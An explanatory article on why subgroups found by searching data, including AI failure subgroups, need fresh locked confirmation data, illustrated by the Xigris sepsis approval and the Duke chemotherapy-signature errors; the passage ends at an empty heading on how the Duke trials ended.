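# Validating algorithm-found risk subgroups before they guide approvals and restrictions

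## Why a subgroup found by an algorithm needs fresh data

A subgroup is a set of people or inputs defined by characteristics known before the outcome. Examples are women over 70 with diabetes and chest X-rays from a portable scanner. Machine-learning researchers often call a subgroup a slice. In subgroup analysis, researchers ask whether an outcome such as death, recovery on a drug or a mistake by a diagnostic program is more common inside the subgroup than outside it. Based on the answer, a regulator may license a drug for some patients and not others, a doctor may spare a patient chemotherapy that offers little benefit, and a hospital may stop using a program on patients for whom it makes too many mistakes.

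Algorithms make it easy to examine many subgroups at once. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) describes a search of clinical-trial data that cuts each patient measurement at four points and defines each subgroup by one or two of the resulting conditions. Even two measurements, such as age and blood pressure, yield 16 conditions and up to 136 candidate subgroups. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) counts 34,716 possible subgroups in hospital records with 91 features, using no more than two features at a time.

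A search on that scale will turn up subgroups that look unusual in the data searched and ordinary everywhere else. Discovery data are the data an analyst searches to find or define a subgroup. Confirmation data played no part in finding, defining or tuning it, so the luck of the search cannot carry over into them. (Statisticians have also devised methods that find and test a subgroup within one dataset.)

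### Prognostic, predictive and failure subgroups

An analyst has to confirm different things depending on what the subgroup is supposed to show. Patients in a prognostic subgroup have a different risk of an outcome from other patients, whatever treatment they receive. For example, people whose cancer has spread by the time of diagnosis die sooner, on average, than people whose cancer has not, across the usual treatments. Such a finding can guide the choice of treatment because how much a patient can gain depends on their risk. If chemotherapy prevents a third of recurrences, it lowers a 30% risk of recurrence by 10 percentage points and a 3% risk by one, while both patients face the same side effects.

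A predictive subgroup is a group of patients in whom a treatment's effect differs from its effect in other patients. *Predictive Biomarker*, by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, gives the example of pemetrexed, a lung-cancer drug. Patients with squamous tumours, a type identified under the microscope, are likely to survive for less time on pemetrexed than on other standard chemotherapies. A predictive subgroup can justify approving a drug for one group only, or barring another group from taking it.

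A failure subgroup is one in which an AI system errs more often than it does elsewhere. Subbaswamy and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, built a program, modelled on a deployed system, that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The chance that it ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who did not was 0.986 over all 60,998 hospital stays and 0.81 among 562 patients with anaemia and lung disease. A finding like that can lead a hospital to restrict the program, or a developer to collect more training data from the group. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, subgroup results for imaging devices mostly go into the labelling, but they can become critical to authorisation when a manufacturer claims a certain performance in that subgroup.

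Prognostic and predictive subgroups are easy to confuse. Suppose 60% of patients with some blood marker survive two years on a new drug, against 40% of patients without it. If the figures on the standard treatment are also 60% and 40%, the marker is purely prognostic and gives no reason to prefer either treatment, though the drug may seem to work better in patients with the marker. A predictive marker can also look irrelevant. Survival on the new drug might be 60% with or without the marker, while on the standard treatment it is 40% with the marker and 60% without. The drug then adds 20 percentage points for patients with the marker and nothing for the rest. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* describes both patterns (the percentages here are invented) and concludes that studies of treated patients alone generally cannot distinguish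 prognostic from predictive markers.

To establish a predictive subgroup, researchers therefore usually compare treatment with control both inside and outside it, and use an interaction test to check whether the treatment effect differs between the groups. A significant benefit in one group and a non-significant one in the other is not enough, since the second group may simply be smaller. Even a real interaction may not change the choice of treatment. If the new drug helps both groups by different amounts, most patients should get it unless toxicity or cost weighs against it. Trials do not always need to include marker-negative patients. The developers of vemurafenib, a melanoma drug for tumours with the BRAF V600E mutation, ran their definitive trials only in patients with the mutation, because laboratory and early clinical evidence that the drug would not work in others was so strong.

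### Forty subgroups with no real differences

The effect of searching is easiest to see when no subgroup truly differs from the others. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, errs on 10% of 4,000 test cases. The cases fall into 40 separate subgroups of 100, each with a true error rate of 10%.

The rate observed in 100 cases still scatters around the true rate. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that scatter, is

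$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} = 0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. The largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.16 standard errors above the mean. The worst subgroup will therefore show an error rate of about 10 + 2.16 × 3 = 16.5% (an exact binomial calculation puts it nearer 17%). The best-looking subgroup will show about 4%, which someone could mistake for evidence that the classifier is especially safe there.

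Significance tests do not help if the analyst runs 40 of them. With each test at the 5% level, the probability that at least one subgroup passes by chance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) makes the same calculation for eight tests and gets 34%.

Now the analyst collects 100 new cases from the worst subgroup. Their expected error rate is 10%, because the bad luck that put this subgroup at the top of the list does not affect the new cases. If developers retrained the classifier between the two measurements, the fall from 16.5% to 10% would look like a successful repair even if the retraining had changed nothing.

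Selection bias, or the winner's curse, is the exaggeration that arises when an analyst reports the largest of many noisy estimates. In *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, León and Anderson (2026) point out that, because of this selection, a confidence interval computed as if the subgroup had been chosen in advance contains the true effect less often than its nominal level implies. They cite European Medicines Agency guidance which warns that selection biases any estimate singled out for being extreme. They also note that regulators have restricted approvals to a subgroup after a trial with a positive result in its whole population.

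A stricter test reduces false alarms but does not correct the estimated error rates. If the 5% significance level is divided by 40, a subgroup must show an error rate of about 19% to count as a finding. A subgroup whose true rate is 15% will then be reported only when its sample happens to show 19% or more, so any reported figure for it will be too high. Methods that control the false discovery rate have the same problem. They limit the share of reported subgroups that are spurious, averaged over repeated studies, but do not correct the error rates reported for the genuine ones.

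The same noise affects overall measures of inequality between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated a model that was right 80% of the time in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups was zero, but the usual 95% interval for that variance (obtained by resampling the data) excluded zero in all 1,000 simulated datasets. They then trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners it correctly identified appeared, with high statistical certainty, to differ across racial and age groups, but the interval for the variance included zero after they subtracted the sampling noise.

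Subgroups usually do differ somewhat, so part of an observed excess is real. Lum and colleagues show that the expected observed variance between groups is the true variance plus the average sampling variance. Suppose the true error rates of the 40 subgroups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, equal to the standard error. The worst subgroup will now show an error rate of about 19%, but its rate on new cases will average between 14% and 15%, because half of the excess was noise. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) found a steeper fall in an audit of a language model, reported in *Measurement Under Selection*. One property of the test questions was associated with an error rate 36 points lower in the discovery data, but only 5 points lower in data set aside beforehand. They consider this drop consistent with selection but do not claim that the true difference is zero.

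### What confirmation costs

How many new cases an analyst needs depends on the difference to be detected and on the required power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size that is really there. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for a one-sided test of an error rate against a fixed benchmark:

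$$n = \frac{(a\,s_0 + b\,s_1)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

Here n is the smallest adequate number of new cases, p₀ the benchmark rate and p₁ the higher rate the test should detect. Each s is the standard deviation of a single case's result at the matching rate, √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at 10% and 0.4 at 20%. Both a and b are points of the normal distribution. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, a is 1.645, and for 80% power, b is 0.842. To distinguish 20% from 10%, the analyst needs about 69 new cases from the subgroup. Distinguishing 15% from 10% takes about 250, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. NIST's example uses 90% power to distinguish 20% from 10%, which requires 102 cases.

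These case counts are approximate. A recommended correction for errors coming in whole numbers adds 10 cases to the smaller count and 20 to the larger. NIST also advises having at least 50 cases before using the normal approximation at a 10% rate. The formula assumes that the benchmark is known exactly, so the analyst needs more cases if the error rate outside the subgroup must also be estimated from a modest sample.

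All of these cases must come from inside the subgroup, so validating a rare subgroup can require collecting many records. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' data, patients with anaemia and lung disease made up less than 1% of hospital stays. A hospital that collected records without targeting these patients would need about 27,000 stays to obtain 250 from the subgroup.

Predictive subgroups take even more patients to confirm, because the test compares two treatment effects, each of which is already a difference. If a trial's patients divide equally between a subgroup and the rest, the treatment effect estimated in each half has twice the variance of the effect in the whole trial, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Testing for an interaction as large as the overall treatment effect therefore takes four times as many patients as testing for the overall effect. Watson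 and Holmes (2020), in *Machine learning analysis plans for randomised controlled trials*, add that the more finely an algorithm defines a subgroup, the fewer of the trial's patients belong to it and the lower the power to confirm it.

### What each kind of fresh data can rule out

Chance is only one reason a subgroup may prove unreliable. The subgroup may reflect local conditions, such as one hospital's way of coding diagnoses. Patients or medical practice may change. Another characteristic may account for the difference (confounding). The table lists kinds of confirmation data, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what each can rule out. Every entry under "Chance" assumes a large enough sample.

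| Confirmation data | Chance | Local quirks | Change over time | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout set | Yes | No | No | No |
| External dataset | Yes | Those of the original site | Only if the data are also newer | No |
| Later data from the same source | Yes | No | Up to the date of collection | No |
| Prospective study | Yes | Only with several sites | Up to the end of the study | No |
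| Randomised trial | Yes | Only with several sites | Up to the end of the trial | Yes, for the treatment's effect |

A holdout set is confirmation data made by setting aside part of one dataset before the search begins. It requires no new data collection, and it guards against chance findings. But it comes from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the discovery data, so anything peculiar to them will appear in both parts. Splitting the data after the search does not produce a holdout set. Some search methods randomly split a trial in half many times and keep a subgroup only if its effect appears in both halves at least 90% of the time. In the second of their 2026 papers, León and Anderson show that this requirement closely approximates an ordinary one-sided 5% test on the full data, so the splits add no new information.

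External validation means testing a fixed rule on data from another place, study or population. It can expose quirks that a holdout set would share with the data used to find the rule. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial sepsis-warning program. Its reported performance has varied between hospitals and is worse in populations with more sepsis, accompanying illness and cancer. Their 13 failure subgroups passed significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole list. But their data came from five hospitals in one network, and they could not check the subgroups outside it.

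Later data from the original source are better than an external dataset at revealing change over time, such as a new kind of patient who was absent when the developers tested the program. Which dataset is more useful depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to keep using its own program should worry more about change over time, while a regulator approving a product for a whole country should worry more about peculiarities of the original source.

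Replication does not remove confounding. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model that predicts which patients will still be taking opioids long after surgery. The model performed substantially better in Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than in White patients. The gap appeared again in a second, independent model, but it shrank in both models when the researchers matched the groups on patient characteristics. Although replication showed that the gap was not an accident of one model, it could not establish that race itself was the explanation.

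In prospective validation, researchers set the rule and the analysis plan before enrolling the cases they will test the rule on. They can't adjust the rule to fit outcomes that haven't happened yet, and they can measure those outcomes uniformly instead of relying on existing records. This is often enough for a decision about a prognostic or failure subgroup. If the claim is only that certain patients die more often, or that a program errs more often on them, researchers don't need to know why.

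A claim about a treatment's effect needs a randomised trial, with patients from inside and outside the subgroup in both arms. Random assignment makes treated and untreated patients comparable within each group. But it does not determine who belongs to the subgroup, so the marker that defines the subgroup may be a proxy for something else, such as age. This makes little difference to prescribing as long as the marker and the real cause go together, but it can mislead doctors who apply the rule to a population where they do not. Randomisation also does not help if the algorithm found the subgroup by searching the same trial. Watson and Holmes offer a way to test held-out predictions within one trial while strictly controlling false positives, but they still say that a clinically important subgroup needs an independent follow-up trial designed around it.

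### Why the rule must be locked first

Data are no longer fresh once someone has used them to make choices. A locked rule is a model whose form, inputs and cut-offs are all fixed before confirmation starts. Suppose the analyst with the 40 subgroups checks the suspect one in new data and finds an unremarkable error rate of 10%. The analyst might then move the age boundary from 60 to 65, or look at a different clinic. If the analyst compares five such alternatives, each with 100 separate new cases and a true error rate of 10%, the highest observed rate will average about 13.5%, and the chance that at least one alternative is statistically significant at the 5% level is about 23%. Overlap between the alternatives reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Because the analyst used the new data to choose the revised subgroup, confirming it requires another dataset.

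The analyst has to lock the outcome, the statistical test and the size of difference that will count as confirmation, as well as the boundary of the subgroup. Repantis and colleagues, for example, set their numerical cut-offs at medians in the discovery data, applied them unchanged to the holdout set, and decided beforehand to require a difference of at least 10 points there. Watson and Holmes want the analysis plan written before anyone explores the trial's primary data, because the choice of algorithm and candidate variables can also bias the result.

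For a failure subgroup, the locked rule includes the AI system. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that retraining their program with more patients from its worst subgroup raised its performance there. If a developer updates a system between discovery and confirmation, the confirmation tests a different system, and a pass or a fail provides little evidence about the old one.

### When confirmation fails

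A subgroup that fails a test on new data may not have a higher error rate after all, or the test may have been too small to detect it. With 100 new cases, a subgroup whose true error rate is 15% passes a one-sided test against a 10% rate, at the 5% significance level, only about half the time. The winner's curse makes this worse, because analysts tend to plan the new study around the exaggerated rate from the old one. An analyst who assumes that an observed rate of 16.5% is the true rate will calculate that about 154 new cases give 80% power. If the true rate is 12%, that study has only about 22% power, and reaching 80% would take nearly 1,500 cases.

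Small audits of AI systems can be even less likely to detect a real difference. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits the size of their own, with 55 to 80 examples in each of the discovery and holdout sets, and planted one real 10-point difference in the error rate. Fewer than 4% of the simulated audits both found the difference in the discovery set and confirmed it in the holdout set. They therefore don't conclude that a pattern is absent when it fails their check.

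A confidence interval is more informative here than whether the test is significant. If a classifier makes 12 errors on 100 new cases, the error rate is not significantly different from 10%. The 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 7% to about 20%, so the subgroup may have no problem, or the classifier may err twice as often in it as it should.

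## Xigris: a sepsis drug approved for a subgroup defined by a risk score

In November 2001 the FDA approved drotrecogin alfa (activated), which Eli Lilly sold as Xigris, to reduce deaths from severe sepsis. Sepsis is the body's harmful response to infection, and doctors called it severe when organs began to fail. The approval covered only patients at high risk of death, and the FDA named a scoring system, APACHE II, as one way to identify them. The evidence that these patients benefited and others did not came from the same trial that had suggested dividing patients by risk. Later trials found no benefit in lower-risk patients or in patients with septic shock, and Lilly withdrew the drug in October 2011.

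### How APACHE II works

APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation II) measures how ill an adult is on entering intensive care. Doctors take the worst values of 12 measurements over the first 24 hours, including temperature, blood pressure, blood acidity and level of consciousness, and give each one points based on how far it is from normal. Age can add as many as 6 points. Severe long-standing illness, such as cirrhosis or a suppressed immune system, can add as many as 5. The maximum score is 71.

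A formula from 1985 converts the score into R, the probability of dying in hospital:

$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} = -3.517 + 0.146 \times \text{score} + \text{adjustments}$$

The adjustments are for the patient's diagnosis and for emergency surgery. Without them, a score of 15 corresponds to a 21% risk of death, 25 to 53% and 35 to 83%. Each extra point raises the odds of death by about 16% anywhere on the scale, so 25 is not a natural boundary.

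The score's designers built it to predict death, so high scorers form a prognostic subgroup. Restricting a drug to that subgroup on the grounds that other patients don't benefit treats the subgroup as predictive of the drug's effect, which requires separate evidence.

### The PROWESS trial

Xigris is a manufactured version of activated protein C, a natural protein that limits clotting and inflammation. Bernard, Vincent and colleagues (2001) reported its main trial, PROWESS, in *Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis*. Lilly funded the trial. Investigators at 164 centres in 11 countries randomly assigned patients with severe sepsis to a 96-hour infusion of the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the drug.

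Lilly planned to enrol 2,280 patients, but enrolment ended early, at the second of two planned interim analyses, because the difference in deaths had crossed a preset threshold. Of the 1,690 patients who received an infusion, 24.7% on the drug and 30.8% on placebo died within 28 days (P = 0.005). That is one life saved for every 16 patients treated. But stopping a trial when its results look unusually good is a form of selection bias that tends to exaggerate the benefit. Serious bleeding affected 3.5% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo.

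Bernard and colleagues wrote that the effect was consistent across subgroups, including those defined by APACHE II, but did not show the data. They counted a subgroup as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its relative risk included the whole trial's relative risk of 0.80. This is a weak test. Among the lowest-scoring patients, the interval ran from 0.78 to 2.02, which just included 0.80 but was equally compatible with a doubling of deaths.

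The missing figures are in the FDA's *Questions for AIDAC*, a paper for the agency's Anti-Infective Drugs Advisory Committee. The last two rows below combine its counts.

| APACHE II score | Deaths on Xigris | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–19 | 33 of 218 (15%) | 26 of 215 (12%) | 1.25 (0.78–2.02) |
| 20–24 | 49 of 218 (22%) | 57 of 222 (26%) | 0.88 (0.63–1.22) |
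| 25–29 | 48 of 204 (24%) | 58 of 162 (36%) | 0.66 (0.48–0.91) |
| 30–53 | 80 of 210 (38%) | 118 of 241 (49%) | 0.78 (0.65–0.96) |
| Below 25 | 82 of 436 (19%) | 83 of 437 (19%) | 0.99 (0.75–1.30) |
| 25 and above | 128 of 414 (31%) | 176 of 403 (44%) | 0.71 (0.59–0.85) |

All of the apparent benefit was in patients scoring 25 or above, whose mortality was 13 percentage points lower on the drug. The analysis plan had fixed the four score bands, so nobody chose their boundaries to improve the result. But an interaction test across the four bands gave P = 0.09, which is suggestive at most. Comparing the odds ratios above and below 25 gives P of about 0.02, but this overstates the evidence because 25 was one of three possible boundaries and was chosen after the results were known. The FDA's reviewers also examined organ failures, shock, clotting, age and heparin use.

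### A pattern that faded halfway through

In June 1999, while the trial was running, Lilly amended the protocol to exclude more patients who were likely to die of something other than sepsis, and in August it changed the manufacturing process. The FDA's clinical reviewers compared results before and after the amendment. Under the original protocol, among patients scoring 3 to 19, 21 of 92 died on the drug and 9 of 93 on placebo. Under the amended protocol, 12 of 126 died on the drug and 17 of 122 on placebo, which favoured the drug.

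Under the amended protocol, 14% of patients in the two lower bands combined (scores below 25) died on the drug, against 19% on placebo, a relative risk of 0.73. The relative risk for patients scoring 25 or above was 0.67. The interaction test gave P = 0.03 before the amendment and P = 0.85 after it. If the FDA had used the later patients to test the pattern found in the earlier ones, it would have found the benefit in high scorers again, but not the difference between high and low scorers.

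The patients enrolled later were a poor confirmation set because the entry criteria and the drug's manufacturing had both changed and the numbers were small. The reviewers accepted that the bad result in the lowest risk band could be due to chance, but they still thought it large enough to require further study of lower-risk patients.

It was also unclear which part of the score mattered. The reviewers found that the points for long-standing illness had the strongest interaction with treatment (P = 0.01). Among patients with such points, 28% died on the drug and 47% on placebo, compared with 24% and 27% among the rest. The interaction P values were 0.18 for the acute measurements and 0.36 for age. A single cut-off of 25 groups patients who reach it mainly through abnormal acute measurements with those who reach it partly through age and long-standing illness.

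### The FDA's decision

The advisory committee met in October 2001 and split 10–10 on whether the data supported approval. BioCentury's *FDA panel split on Xigris* described several votes as ambiguous and counted only eight firm votes in favour. Members worried about the changes to the protocol and the product. The FDA had also asked them whether any licence should be limited to patients with a poorer prognosis.

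The agency approved the drug on 21 November with that limit. According to the FDA's *Product Approval Information* (2001), Xigris was for adults with severe sepsis "who have a high risk of death (e.g., as determined by APACHE II)". The indication contained no cut-off score, but the description of a further trial gave a score of 24 or less as an example of lower risk. *An Update on Activated Protein C (Xigris) In the Management of Sepsis* (Alaniz, 2010) defines high risk as a score of 25 or higher. On the day of the approval, CNN Money (2001) quoted a commentator who was waiting to see how pharmacies and insurers would apply the criteria. It reported a benefit of 13 percent in higher-risk patients, which was the percentage-point difference in the selected subgroup. The difference in the whole trial was 6 points.

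Lilly committed to testing the drug in about 11,350 lower-risk adults, with a final report due in June 2005. It also agreed to study about 2,000 high-risk adults to find out whether low-dose heparin, another anticlotting drug, affected mortality. All of them would receive Xigris, so the study could not show whether Xigris itself saved lives. Lilly did not commit to a placebo-controlled trial in the patients for whom the FDA had just approved the drug.

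### A different subgroup in Europe

European regulators reviewed the same trial but defined eligible patients differently. In the *Xigris EPAR scientific discussion* (2004), assessors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed that the benefit seemed to lie in the two upper APACHE II bands, but judged that selecting patients by score would not be manageable in practice. They wanted criteria based on organ dysfunction or shock, so the European label specified severe sepsis with multiple organ failure.

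In PROWESS, 168 of 634 patients with at least two failing organs died on the drug (26.5%), against 216 of 637 on placebo (33.9%). Among the remaining patients, subtracting from the trial totals gives 42 deaths out of 216 on the drug (19%) and 43 out of 203 on placebo (21%). The EMA's assessors pointed out that the reduction in deaths was significant only in the first group. But an interaction test on these counts gives P of about 0.37, so the trial provided almost no evidence that the drug's relative effect depended on the number of failing organs. The FDA's reviewers had likewise concluded that APACHE II predicted response better than organ failures did.

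The European definition covered more of the PROWESS patients, since 75% had at least two failing organs and about 48% scored 25 or more. A patient with a score of 20 and two failing organs fitted only the European label, while one with a score of 28 and one failing organ fitted only the American label. The EMA, like the FDA, asked for more data on patients with less severe sepsis.

### ADDRESS and PROWESS-SHOCK

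The trial the FDA had required in lower-risk patients became known as ADDRESS. Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) for adults with severe sepsis and a low risk of death*, randomly assigned the drug or placebo to adults with severe sepsis who had an APACHE II score below 25 or only one failing organ. Some patients with high scores qualified because they had only one failing organ. At its full planned size, the trial could have detected a fall in mortality of about two percentage points.

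ADDRESS stopped early because it had little chance of showing a benefit. Among 2,613 patients with results at 28 days, 18.5% of those on the drug and 17.0% of those on placebo had died. The relative risk was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.28, so a reduction in deaths of more than about 8% was unlikely. Serious bleeding during the infusion occurred in 2.4% of patients on the drug and 1.2% of those on placebo.

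Lilly later funded PROWESS-SHOCK, a multinational double-blind trial that began in 2008. It enrolled patients with septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low and the patient needs drugs to support it. The Hospitalist reported that the trial enrolled 1,697 patients and that, after 28 days, 223 of 846 patients on Xigris (26.4%) and 202 of 834 on placebo (24.2%) had died. These counts give a relative risk of 1.09, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.28. Wiki Journal Club's *PROWESS-SHOCK* reports no benefit at 90 days either. Lilly withdrew Xigris worldwide in October 2011, before the full results appeared in print.

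### What the later trials showed about the subgroup

ADDRESS supported the FDA's decision to withhold the drug from lower-risk patients. Doctors who followed the restriction spared those patients a risk of bleeding with no detectable gain in survival. But the result did not confirm that high-risk patients responded differently, because it would have been the same whether the drug worked only in patients scoring above 25 or in nobody. To find out which was true, investigators also had to repeat the placebo comparison in patients scoring above 25.

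PROWESS-SHOCK came closest to retesting the high-score subgroup, but its investigators selected patients by shock, not by score. The two criteria overlap but don't select the same patients. In PROWESS, about 71% of patients were in shock, and 48% scored 25 or more. On placebo, 24% of patients died in PROWESS-SHOCK, compared with 44% in the high-scoring subgroup of PROWESS. A defender of the original subgroup could therefore argue that the later trial tested the drug in patients at lower risk of death.

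That argument is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Suppose that half the PROWESS-SHOCK patients scored 25 or more, roughly the share in PROWESS. Suppose also that 32% of these high scorers died on placebo, compared with 16% of the other patients, which averages to the observed 24%. If Xigris had cut deaths among the high scorers by 29%, as in PROWESS, their mortality would have been about 23%. To reach the 26.4% observed on the drug overall, mortality among the others would have had to rise from 16% to about 30%. Even at the end of the trial's confidence interval most favourable to the drug, it would have had to rise to about 22%. In ADDRESS, mortality on the drug was only 1.5 percentage points higher than on placebo.

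This calculation depends on assumed death rates. It can't exclude a small benefit in high scorers or a benefit in some narrower group, but it makes a benefit as large as the one in PROWESS unlikely. By the end of the decade, there was substantial evidence against the effect that had justified the approved subgroup, but no one had directly tested the score-based rule.

### Was the 2001 decision reasonable?

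The FDA had a strong case for acting. Bernard and colleagues estimated that severe sepsis killed at least 225,000 people a year in the United States. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2001) described Xigris in its approval statement as the first approved treatment, and noted that doctors had been limited to supportive care while they treated the underlying infection. The main result of PROWESS, a large randomised trial, was a significant reduction in deaths. Jay Siegel, who co-signed the approval letter, began his account of the decision, *Assessing the use of activated protein C in the treatment of severe sepsis* (2002), with that result. If the estimate for high-risk patients was right, the drug saved one life for every eight of them treated, and waiting for another trial would have led to many avoidable deaths.

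The restriction can also be defended without assuming that the drug's proportional effect varied with risk, because the same proportional reduction in deaths saves more lives among patients at higher risk. On this view, the FDA took a positive overall result and applied it to the patients for whom the balance of benefit and harm looked best. Approving the drug for all patients like those in PROWESS would have exposed more people to a treatment that turned out not to work.

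However, this defence relies on the overall result, which came from a single trial that was stopped early and whose conduct had troubled the advisory committee. The FDA could have approved the drug for high-risk patients and still required a second placebo-controlled trial in them. With 90% power and a two-sided 5% test, that trial would have needed about 600 patients to detect the reduction in mortality from 44% to 31% seen in PROWESS, or about 2,500 to detect half that reduction. Both numbers are far below the 11,350 patients planned for the lower-risk trial.

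Recruiting patients would have been difficult. Once a drug is licensed as life-saving, doctors may be unwilling to assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo. The FDA had foreseen this problem for lower-risk patients and asked its committee whether an unrestricted licence would make a placebo-controlled trial in that group harder to run. The same concern applied to the high-risk patients covered by the licence. A trial already recruiting when the approval took effect would have had a better chance of finishing. Doctors did later enrol severely ill patients in a placebo-controlled trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, but it began more than six years after the approval.

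## Gene-expression tests in cancer: the Duke trials, TAILORx and MINDACT

A gene-expression test can start from thousands of measurements, whereas APACHE II uses a few that any intensive-care doctor can interpret. A laboratory measures how active each gene is in a tumour, usually from the amount of RNA the cells make from it. An algorithm then picks the genes whose activity is associated with an outcome and combines them into a score, and a cut-off on the score defines the subgroup. Because there are far more genes than patients, some combination will fit almost any discovery data, and a doctor can't spot a faulty one by looking at it.

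Researchers at Duke University began using gene-expression tests to choose patients' chemotherapy within about a year of publishing their method. The developers of two breast-cancer tests, Oncotype DX and MammaPrint, took much longer. They first checked fixed formulas on stored tumour samples. Two large trials, TAILORx and MINDACT, then enrolled almost 17,000 women to find out whether some could safely skip chemotherapy.

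### The Duke signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a way of predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work against a patient's cancer. They used the NCI-60, a panel of human tumour cell lines (cancer cells that laboratories keep growing) on which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests drugs. For each drug, they picked the cell lines most sensitive and most resistant to it and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. From those genes they built a model, or signature, that predicted from a new tumour's gene activity whether the drug would work. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) note in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* that data for the panel are public for every chemotherapy drug in use, so the method could have guided almost any choice of chemotherapy.

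The Duke group claimed to have found predictive subgroups, since patients with a "sensitive" signature for a drug were supposed to gain more from it than from the alternative. In 2007 the group published signatures for two more drugs. With European colleagues, it also tested its method on tumours from a breast-cancer trial and suggested that choosing treatment by signature could raise the response rate from 44% to 70%.

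Duke opened three trials that used the signatures to help choose patients' treatment. The figures below come from the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which the NCI requested after the trials ran into problems.

| Patients | Drugs the tests chose between | Planned | Enrolled | Terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, before surgery | Doxorubicin or docetaxel | 270 | 56 | November 2010 |
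| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin or pemetrexed, each with gemcitabine | 80 | 47 | November 2010 |
| Early lung cancer, after surgery | Vinorelbine or pemetrexed, each with cisplatin | 117 | 24 | February 2011 |

The evidence would have been thin even if every published result had been correct. The group had tried the cisplatin signature on ovarian cancers but not on tumours from patients with lung cancer, the disease studied in the trial. It had tried the pemetrexed signature only on 17 lung-cancer cell lines. In a grant application of March 2008, five months after Duke had registered a trial that used the pemetrexed test, Potti wrote that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the test to stratify patients.

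### What Baggerly and Coombes found

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes were statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, where colleagues wanted to use the Duke method. Baggerly and Coombes could not reproduce the results from the published description, so they worked backwards from the posted data and figures to infer what the Duke group had done.

Some gene lists were off by one row. When Baggerly and Coombes checked the activity of the 45 items on the published cisplatin list, sensitive and resistant cell lines did not separate. When they moved down one row in the data table, the lines separated clearly, and the software reproduced the published figure exactly. This shift accounted for 41 of the 45 items. The Duke paper had singled out the other four as making biological sense because they measured ERCC1, ERCC4 and FANCM, genes that help cells repair the DNA damage cisplatin causes.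 Two of those four were not on the type of chip that had produced the data.

A shifted gene list need not harm anyone if the software uses the right genes, though it stops outsiders from checking the work. Reversed labels are more dangerous, because doctors following a signature that otherwise works would give the drug to the patients least likely to respond. In the data posted for doxorubicin, the "sensitive" group included a cell line called NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for resistance to Adriamycin, a brand of doxorubicin. The pemetrexed labels were reversed too. Whenever Baggerly and Coombes had more than one source for a drug, at least two disagreed about which cell lines were sensitive.

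The confirmation data also contained errors. The Duke group had reported testing the doxorubicin signature on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, but only 84 of the samples were distinct. One appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The group replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct and six were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

In a 2007 letter with a colleague, Baggerly and Coombes had also objected that Duke combined training and test sets when developing its models. This can compromise a test even if nobody looks at the test patients' outcomes. When the test patients' gene profiles help shape the model, adding or removing one patient can change the prediction for another, so there is no locked rule to confirm.

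The method for combining drugs had a similar fault. For a four-drug treatment of paclitaxel, fluorouracil, doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide, Baggerly and Coombes inferred from formulas left in a spreadsheet that Duke had added the four drugs' separate probabilities of working and subtracted the product of all four. If each drug has a 50% chance of working, this gives 1.94, which can't be a probability. For independent drugs, the chance that at least one works would be 94%. All the values came out above 1, so the Duke group rescaled them to make the largest 1 and the smallest 0. A patient's score then depended on who else was in the dataset. The group used two other formulas for two other combinations.

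The European study used tumours from a randomised trial, so it looked like the strongest confirmation. But the laboratory had processed all the samples from one treatment arm after those from the other and on a different scanner. Any difference between the arms could therefore have come from the equipment. The best single result was for cyclophosphamide, with a reported 0.943 chance that the signature ranked a responder above a non-responder. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction gave 0.348, which is worse than guessing. They also pointed out that cyclophosphamide does not directly affect cell lines, because the body has to convert it into its active form. The panel therefore could not have shown which lines were sensitive to it.

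Potti and Nevins had responded to the 2007 letter by calling their approach "reproducible and robust" and citing their newer papers as evidence. Baggerly and Coombes found further errors in those papers. When they followed the published method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

### How the trials ended

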